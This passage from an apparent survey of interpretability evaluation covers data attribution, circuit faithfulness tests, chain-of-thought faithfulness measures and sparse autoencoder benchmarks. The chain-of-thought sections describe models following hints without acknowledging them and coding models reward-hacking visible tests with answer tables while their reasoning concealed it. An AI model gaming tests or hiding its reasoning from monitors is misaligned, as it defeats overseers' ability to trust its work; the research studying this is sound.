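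Tian and colleagues propose a formal requirement for selection, called Shapley-informativeness. It requires that, for most random selections of a given size, the sum of the values be enough to predict the model's performance to within a small error. Data Shapley often fails this requirement when the utility function is overall accuracy. But meeting it doesn't make the highest-valued selection a good one, because the requirement allows any rule for turning sums into predictions. The values in the hospital example meet it, since a sum of 0.7 always means 70% accuracy and a sum of 0.65 always means 100%, but a developer would have to know that the lower sum is better.

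Attribution methods for language models show a similar split between mixed-quality and ordinary data, although they don't use Shapley values. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports almost perfect precision at finding harmful examples mixed into a fine-tuning dataset. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* also reports some success with harmful data mixed into benign data. But for most of the ordinary behaviours it studied, no attribution method beat removing documents at random. For example, removing 10% of the documents, chosen by attribution, didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

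The post also found that training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems alone, was enough to reproduce most of the model's assistant-like behaviours. If many parts of a dataset can each teach the same behaviour, removing one of them changes little, just as the model still works when one of the two adult hospitals is removed, but not when both are. Goodfire's success shows that filtering can still work on a harmful behaviour that nobody planted.

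## Does a high faithfulness score show that an explanation is right?

Wrong or incomplete explanations can get high faithfulness scores, both in tests of circuits and in tests of the reasons that language models give for their own answers. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Redundancy makes circuits harder to check this way, because removing a redundant part may change little and lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the part does nothing.

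### A circuit that completes a sentence

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus that for "John". Over many such sentences, the difference averages 3.56, and the model favours the right name 99.3% of the time.

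The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to steer a third group, called name movers, away from "John", so that the name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it:

1. Write sentences on the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so no answer is clearly right.
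2. Record each head's output at each position, and average it over these sentences.
3. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average.
4. Record the logit difference, and average it over many sentences.

They replaced a head's output with its average rather than with zero because later components may rely on that average. They computed the averages on sentences with three different names because the ordinary sentences always repeat a name, so an average over those would still contain the information that a name was repeated.

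Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when only the circuit *C* is intact, and let *F*(*M*) be the average for the whole model. Faithfulness requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

### Circuit completeness and minimality

This isn't enough, as Wang and colleagues had already found. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else did the copying instead.

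Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, A and B, and scores 3 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. A circuit containing only A also scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half of what the model uses. Heat maps have the same problem with the X-ray network that answers "cancer" when it sees either a tumour or a timestamp.

Circuit completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset *K* of the circuit,

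|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small,

where "\ *K*" means that the parts in *K* are ablated. If *K* is the whole of A, the circuit drops to 0 while the model still scores 3 thanks to B, so the circuit fails.

Minimality requires every component *v* in the circuit to matter in some situation. For each *v* there must be a subset *K* of the other components for which

|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*}))| is large.

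The subset is necessary, again, because of redundancy. In a circuit made of A and B, removing one piece of A doesn't change the score if B is present, but lowers it from 3 to 0 if B has already been removed.

Nobody can check circuit completeness exhaustively, since even 26 whole heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the circuit passed. They then searched for the worst subsets by adding one component at a time and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the completeness requirement they had set for it.

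They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's 0.46, but tests on random subsets easily showed that it was incomplete. Anyone who chose between the two by faithfulness alone would have picked the worse explanation.

The study also included a small task test. If the model works by noticing which name is repeated, repeating the other name should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding a sentence about John gave a rate of 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but weaker evidence for the 26-head circuit, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

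More recent work tends to report the effect of removing a circuit alongside its faithfulness. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 predictions. Fourteen circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the predicted word, but removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a score for how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores circuits in six ways because a single faithfulness measure can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Comparison with random circuits is also common, but it is a much easier test to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but a circuit missing half its mechanism could probably do that too.

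### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

An average score can also hide what happens in rare cases. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, on a scale where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the whole model, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. When GPT-2 wrongly answered "John", the circuit usually answered "Mary".

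In one test set, the model made 225 errors in 26,000 sentences. A circuit could reproduce none of these errors and still agree with the model more than 99% of the time. Circuits found by automatic methods had the same problem, even when the methods were designed to match the model's full output instead of the right answer. The circuits, including the 26-head circuit, matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

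The gap may arise simply because the model only narrowly prefers its wrong answers, so any small disturbance flips them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model preferred just as narrowly. For one model answering science questions, this removed the gap, as agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. But for the indirect-object sentences, a gap remained for every circuit.

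Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts missing from the circuit. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. This did better than random additions of the same kind, and better than raising the wrong name's score by a fixed amount. In a separate experiment, though, raising the score by a fixed amount reproduced at least as many errors as a more principled fix, so they treat error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test.

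The result is a concern for safety work that relies on circuits, because a hidden flaw may affect only a small share of a model's answers, and a circuit with a faithfulness score near 1 could leave out the components that cause it.

### Networks with a known circuit

The true circuits in GPT-2 are unknown, so it is hard to check whether a faithfulness test can tell a right explanation from a wrong one. Networks compiled from a program have known circuits, but they look nothing like trained networks because most of their weights are zero. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) offers a compromise with 86 small transformers that learn by ordinary gradient descent but are constrained to implement a circuit chosen in advance.

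They assign each step of a known program to a component of the network. During training, they run the network on one input while overwriting a component's signal with its value from a second input. They make the same swap in the program and train the network until the two outputs match. This alone would still let components with no assigned step affect the output. They therefore also overwrite those components and penalise the network if its output changes. The 16 main networks passed both checks on every validation example.

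ACDC tests connections one at a time and discards those that hardly matter. On these networks, it clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (*p* ≈ 0.0004), whereas earlier tests on ordinary models had not separated the two so clearly. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, did poorly, but a version using integrated gradients rivalled ACDC. This is a rare case in which the method with better axioms, here the integrated gradients version, also did better in a test. The networks are small and mostly perform one task each, so the ranking may not hold for large language models.

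### Choosing the worse of two circuits

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to decide which of several circuits to accept. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the wrong circuit gets the higher score.

They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so neither could gain an advantage by keeping more of the model. For each circuit they computed two numbers on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first, the faithfulness score, was the negative KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The second, *Q*, was the measure they used to check that score. It was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, even when the model was wrong, after they replaced signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts (resampling). They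 counted a misranking whenever the circuit with the lower *Q* had the higher faithfulness score.

The first experiment involved no discovery method. Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models, and the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks, and swapped some of their parts for others. With resampled signals, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the pretrained models. With zeros in place of resampled signals, the rate could be far higher. One task, Greater-Than, asks for a plausible end year in a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18__". There the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is no better than tossing a coin. (For this task, *Q* counts plausible years instead of agreement with the model.)

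The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods. Here are the misranking rates for pairs from the same method in the pretrained models, with the average loss in *Q* from following the score:

| Method | Misranked, resampled signals | Average loss, resampled signals | Misranked, average signals | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
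| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP (learns which connections to keep) | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The misranking rates were 13.2% to 24.4%, but the losses were small. Each prompt was tested with three sets of replacement signals, so for a task with one answer per prompt, *Q* is calculated from 300 answers. A loss of 0.87 points is fewer than three answers, and some of these misrankings may be due to chance. The discovered circuits were often close in quality, which makes any score look unreliable at ranking them. The edited circuits varied more, and among those in the pretrained models, 12% of misrankings involved a loss of at least five points with resampled signals, while 65% did with zeros as the replacement signals.

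### Is the yardstick any better?

*Q* also comes from an ablation, always with resampled signals, so it shares the distortions of a faithfulness score that uses resampling but not those of one that uses zeros. Part of the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% may therefore reflect only a difference between the two kinds of ablation, and someone who preferred zeros could blame resampling for it. There are independent reasons to distrust zeros, since an ordinary head rarely outputs exactly zero, but the experiment alone doesn't show which method is at fault.

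*Q* also measures behaviour, and a circuit can give the model's answers through a different mechanism. In one InterpBench network, the true circuit agreed with the model on 97.78% of answers, while circuits of the same size from EAP with integrated gradients all averaged 100%. Those circuits therefore scored higher on *Q* than the one Gupta and colleagues had trained into the network. Geng and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to have shown failures in ranking behaviour.

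The most convincing cases are those where the true circuit is known and the difference is large. In another InterpBench network, the zero-ablation score misranked the true circuit and an edited one in 71.7% of pairs, and the circuit with the higher score agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. A researcher using this score would usually have chosen a badly damaged circuit over the true one. When signals were resampled instead of set to zero, the score misranked 1.1% of the same pairs.

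Geng and colleagues think ablation causes misranking because it changes the signals that the circuit receives. A component that works well with its usual inputs may fail with replacements, and a worse circuit may happen to work better with them. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which *Q* differed by at least half a point and the misranking appeared on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored random selections of the model's original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

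This supports their explanation, especially because each correction had to work on new prompts. But 50 attempts is a lot, and restored signals can carry information that the circuit couldn't have computed. It would help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

These errors matter more when a discovery method optimises for faithfulness, because the search will find any circuit that exploits them. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small, with a reward for small circuits and a penalty if faithfulness fell too low. He added three checks for circuits that only exploit the reward: whether the circuit contains the components previously found by hand, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails. For a task about choosing "he" or "she", the circuit had a faithfulness of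 0.997 and passed all three. The removal check is the most useful, because it could have revealed a redundant pathway. Containing all seven known components is weaker evidence, because the circuit has 628 connections and the model has only 158 components.

Even with such checks, two careful teams can disagree. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, note that both original accounts in the dispute about networks that learn group operations had passed peer review, but could not be compared because the teams used different methods. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, where people can keep revising the assessment of a circuit after publication.

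### Testing the tests of written explanations

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than a circuit, and people often treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to interpret the model. But a model can write plausible reasons that had little influence on its answer.

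Researchers have proposed several measures of faithfulness for such texts. Four of them alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, replacing it with dots, inserting a mistake, or paraphrasing it. If the model uses the chain, the first three changes should alter its answer and paraphrasing should not. Another measure inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answer. CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to compare which words in the question influenced the answer with which influenced the explanation.

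*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests all seven measures by planting the reason for a model's answer. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy of a model is given the false information that she is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons, so "No, she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random scoring would do half the time.

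The table shows how often the five measures for chains of thought succeeded, with Qwen 2.5 7B first and Gemma 2 9B second.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
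| Paraphrase it | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

No measure was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring slightly above 0.5 in all eight cases, but the difference was significant in only five. Replacing the chain with dots worked well on fact-checking with Qwen but did much worse than guessing with Gemma, so a researcher couldn't rely on it for a new model. Results did not consistently improve with larger versions of Qwen, up to 72 billion parameters.

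Some of the figures need careful reading. The inserted-word test and simulatability, which usually give a simple yes or no, scored between 0.000 and 0.077. They mostly gave both explanations the same verdict, and a tie counts as a failure, so the low scores don't mean that they preferred the unfaithful explanation. The analogy task is also unreliable, because the planted facts didn't take hold there. The models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time, which makes CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on that task hard to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava planted most of the facts in the prompt. When they changed the model's weights instead, the measures generally did slightly worse.

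### Removing the chain

The measures that delete or damage a chain of thought have the same weakness as ablation in a redundant circuit. A model may describe its reasons accurately and still be able to answer without the description.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a clear example. They ask for three properties, where *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain and *A* the answer. The chain should be sufficient, so that someone who reads *C* can predict *A*. It should be complete, which here means that *P* adds nothing about *A* once *C* is known. And it should be necessary, so that changing *C* changes *A*. One of their measures of necessity compares the model's answers with and without access to the chain:

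*D*(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*)),

where *D* is the KL divergence. A larger value should mean a more faithful chain.

They tried it on two models answering difficult science questions with a misleading hint in the prompt, and kept only the questions on which the hint changed the answer. According to four language models acting as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains of thought and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The removal measure ranked the models in the opposite order, and the difference was statistically significant. Measures based on gradients and measures of how well another model could predict the answer from the chain gave the expected order.

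One possible reason is that the hint stays in the prompt after the chain is removed. A model that openly follows the hint can follow it just as well without the chain, so removing the chain changes little. With only two models, however, any measure has an even chance of ordering them correctly by luck, so the result gives little reason to trust the other measures. It is still a good reason to distrust the removal measure.

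If all these measures captured one underlying property, training a model to do better on one should improve the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models and six measures in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Training on one of the four chain-altering measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second, so a developer who reports a gain on one measure can't assume a gain on the others. They also trained for a different kind of measure, which checks whether the answer changes after the model is made to unlearn the knowledge behind a step. This improved the measures that alter or compare text more consistently, in 24 of 30 cases and 23 of 25.

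### Unfaithful but still useful

The judges in Jia and colleagues' experiment applied a strict rule that many studies share. If a hint changes the answer, the chain of thought is faithful only if it acknowledges the hint. Models can score very low under this rule. For example, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier acknowledgement rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that such percentages depend partly on the classifier used to decide whether a chain of thought has acknowledged a hint, so a single figure such as 39% for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't describe a fixed property of the model. Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of their study for this reason.

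The rule itself is also open to dispute. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint makes a chain incomplete rather than false. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful according to other measures. Those measures may be unreliable too, given Zaman and Srivastava's results, but the distinction between an omission and a falsehood seems right.

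Someone checking a model often needs less than full faithfulness. Suppose a model is given a hint that the answer is A. Its chain of thought never mentions the hint, works toward B, and then concludes A without explanation. This chain fails a test that requires it to mention the hint, but a careful reader would still see that something was wrong. Another chain that mentions the hint but leaves out a more important influence would pass the test and be less useful to the reader.

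How much a reader can learn from a chain of thought seems to depend on how hard the hidden influence is to use. In a replication covering 11 models from six families, Arav Dhoot found that models followed simple hints without acknowledging them much more often than expected by chance. When a hint required some computation, they did so only at about the chance rate. This agrees with an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues that unfaithful chains occur mostly on easy tasks. Presumably, when a model needs to work something out in writing, a reader can see the working. If so, chains of thought are most informative about plans that are too complicated for the model to carry out without writing, and a low score on simple hints is weak evidence about those plans. Fewer plans will require writing as models learn to do more without it.

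An explanation can also be less useful in cases that the strict rule ignores. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, a misleading cue did not change the answer in 67% to 76% of cases, and many models didn't mention the cue in those cases either. The paper calls this hidden unfaithfulness, which seems too harsh if the cue had no effect. But a person monitoring the model might well want to know that it had received a suspicious instruction, whether or not it acted on it.

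One direct way to measure usefulness is to pick a kind of misbehaviour and count how often the chain of thought reveals it. Jia and colleagues did this with models trained to repair faulty code. The models were rewarded for passing visible tests, and they often cheated by writing a table of the expected answers. After ordinary training, their chains almost never revealed this. Jia and colleagues then changed the training so that only the written reasoning directly shaped the model's weights. The models still cheated, and about as many of their programs passed the hidden tests as before (roughly a third), but their chains revealed the table much more often. They counted these cases using automatic pattern matching for code that builds such a table. This standard is narrower than a full account of the model's reasons, but it is easier to check.

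## Can the tests tell a trained sparse autoencoder from a partly random one?

Researchers often build circuits out of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead of attention heads, and they look for hidden behaviours by reading descriptions of the latents. Both uses assume that the latents match something in the model. The usual evidence is a good score on a few standard tests, but partly random SAEs can score almost as well.

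### What an SAE learns to do

An SAE's encoder turns the model's activations *x* at some layer into latent activations *z*, and its decoder combines the latents' directions into the approximation *x̂*. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σⱼ |*z*ⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity to encourage sparsity, with strength λ. Some newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the *k* most active latents for each token, and BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per token across a batch.

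This formula doesn't refer to what the model computes. Researchers expected an SAE trained with it to find the model's real features because of the superposition hypothesis. This holds that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction, and that only a few are present at once. If so, an SAE with the right directions can reconstruct an activation from a few latents, while one with the wrong directions should need more latents or make larger errors. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that without the sparsity penalty an SAE could memorise its training data, and that the penalty forces it to concentrate on the most informative features.

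This argument is reasonable but isn't a proof. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions *f*₁ and *f*₂ of length 1, and always occur together with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each has a penalty of 2λ. A single latent in the direction halfway between them, (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2, reconstructs the model's activation equally well when the latent's value is √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The training loss is therefore lower with the wrong latent.

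### Synthetic data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations to test how often SAEs reconstruct well but learn the wrong features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, and checked whether each true feature had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.8, where 1 means identical).

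When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, one of them, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%.

Real features differ greatly in how often they occur, so the second dataset made some much rarer than others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. This is expected, because missing a rare feature adds little to the average error. It is a problem for safety work, where the feature someone is looking for may be rare.

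The data were unusually hard in one respect, because about 20 features shared 100 dimensions, or one for every five, whereas the main real SAEs in the same study had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the data were also easier than reality, because the features occurred independently. They repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, a larger synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, but the average cosine between a latent and the nearest true feature was only 0.32. TopK explained 90% and reached 0.64. So the gap between reconstruction and recovery isn't limited to one unusual dataset, though its size varies a lot with the SAE's design.

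### Freezing part of the SAE

Because nobody knows the true features of a real model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parameters held at or near their random starting values and checked how far their scores fell. In one version, the decoder kept its random directions while the encoder learned normally. In a soft-frozen version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third version, the encoder was frozen and training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder, so which texts activated a latent was largely random.

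Besides reconstruction, they used three common tests:

- Interpretability: this is the usual check on a latent's written description. A language model uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent, and guessing gives 0.5.
- Sparse probing: a simple classifier tries to detect a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, using only the single most relevant latent. Guessing gives 0.5 here too.
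- Causal editing: the researchers transfer some latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages success at changing the country and at leaving everything else alone.

In the headline results, frozen SAEs scored about as well as the fully trained SAE, which looks bad for SAEs. The frozen versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, though these scores don't all come from the same frozen SAE. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

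| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen SAE with the best probing score did badly at editing, and the one that matched the trained SAE at editing lost six points on probing with one latent and nearly 13 with five. The frozen encoder was much less interpretable, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across three layers of two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. On each test, some frozen SAE comes uncomfortably close to the trained one, but it would be too strong to say that frozen SAEs match trained ones.

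An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it fails to change the country but leaves everything else alone. On the other two layers in the study, nearly every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and probed exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485, so the test could hardly have distinguished it from the trained SAE on that layer, which scored 0.527.

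An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that SAEs in their current state do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. The current version treats TopK's success on the synthetic data as an exception and criticizes the tests instead. The evidence better supports this narrower conclusion.

### How random is a soft-frozen SAE?

One could object that the soft-frozen SAE isn't very random. A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting direction, but it leaves plenty of room to learn. Write the latent's direction *d*, of length 1, as a part along its random start *r* and a part perpendicular to it:

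*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

Here training can set *u* to any direction of length 1 perpendicular to *r*. If a true feature is perpendicular to *r*, the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so the latent can be nearly 30 times better aligned with the feature than a random one would usually be.

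A calculation by Korznikov and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They show that the chance of any of the 73,728 random starting directions having a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so a soft-frozen latent almost certainly can't point exactly at the feature. But this doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6, which may be enough to edit the model.

They also tried stricter limits, which test the objection directly. The free component in the table is the largest the limit allows.

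| Lowest allowed cosine | Free component | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (completely frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The objection is right for editing and reconstruction. Even a free component of 0.31 raises the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681 and the variance explained from 43% to 69%, so much of the soft-frozen SAE's success comes from what its decoder learned. For probing, letting the decoder learn makes almost no difference, and the completely frozen decoder does slightly better than the soft-frozen ones.

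Probing is unaffected because it uses only the encoder, which was trained without restriction in every row of that table. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows this by damaging a trained SAE. One experiment shuffles the decoder so that each latent has another latent's direction, and a second replaces all the SAE's weights with random ones while keeping the number of active latents about the same.

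| Test | Trained | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 3 datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version (sae-probes) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

SCR and TPP are tests based on SHIFT, the method that removes a classifier's bias by switching off latents. A completely random SAE scores lower on all six tests, so the tests have some value. But three of them can't detect a decoder that is entirely wrong, and a probing score of 0.744 from random weights could easily be mistaken for the score of a weak but real SAE.

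An SAE can score well even when the language model it is applied to was never trained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, over a wide range of model sizes. In many settings, their interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those of SAEs trained on trained transformers. Presumably this is because a random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a latent can respond consistently to a word or topic even though the network has learned nothing about it. Adebayo and colleagues found the same kind of failure in heat maps, some of which still showed the outline of a bird after the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones.

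### Requirements for the tests themselves

Chanin states five requirements that any good measure of SAE quality should meet:

1. Where the true features are known, better SAEs get better scores.
2. The score rises as an SAE trains.
3. Repeating the test on the same SAE with a different random seed gives nearly the same score.
4. Differences between SAEs are much larger than the score's ordinary fluctuations.
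5. The ranking of SAEs doesn't depend on settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

He checked the six tests above, all from the standard suite SAEBench. SCR and TPP did worst. SCR (spurious correlation removal) trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It then ablates the *N* latents most associated with the bias and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. If the bias lowers accuracy by 30 points and the ablation restores 15, SCR is 0.5. TPP (targeted probe perturbation) ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than related ones.

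Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the tests at 28 points during training. TPP scores fell as training went on for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were ablated. SCR scores fell for two of the four, even at the standard setting of 10 latents. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

The second requirement assumes that training doesn't make an SAE worse. Korznikov and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since an SAE can get better at reconstruction without finding the right features. Chanin's tests on synthetic data therefore matter more. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. He then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with a ranking by how closely their latents matched the true features. A rank correlation of 1 would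 mean perfect agreement.

| Test | Setting | Rank correlation with feature recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for a single feature | 16 latents | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing for a combination of features | 16 latents | +0.87 |
| TPP | 10 latents ablated | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 latents ablated | +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 latents ablated | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 latents ablated | −0.64 |

SCR's ranking of SAEs reverses when the number of ablated latents changes. Even at 10 latents, where the correlation looks fairly good, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built by hand. The perfect SAE's latents were true features and were active exactly when those features were present.

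Chanin found the problem with SCR by stating in advance what a good score must do and checking whether SCR did it. SCR's results had looked plausible and didn't reveal the problem. SCR is close to a task test, because its goal is a classifier that judges people's professions without relying on their gender. Researchers adopted it partly because reconstruction scores seemed too remote from practical use. So a formal requirement exposed a problem in a practical test, the reverse of what happened with heat maps, where task tests exposed methods that satisfied the axioms but didn't help anyone find a flaw.

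SCR might still be a fair measure of how well an SAE removes bias. A dictionary with the wrong features could remove bias better than the right one, for instance if a single latent happened to combine all the information about gender the classifier used. It would then be a mistake to treat success at this task as evidence about the features. But someone who only wants to remove bias would do better to run the test on their own classifier than to trust a general ranking that depends so heavily on the number of latents.

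### Can the tests rank similar SAEs?

Improvements to SAEs tend to be small, so researchers need tests that can detect small differences. Chanin calculates how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be probably real. At 95% confidence, the threshold is about 3.93*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation between repeated runs, estimated from five runs. This is 0.008 for the larger version of sparse probing with five latents. For TPP with 50 latents ablated, it is 0.083. The average TPP score is only 0.094, so one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another for researchers to tell them apart from a single run.

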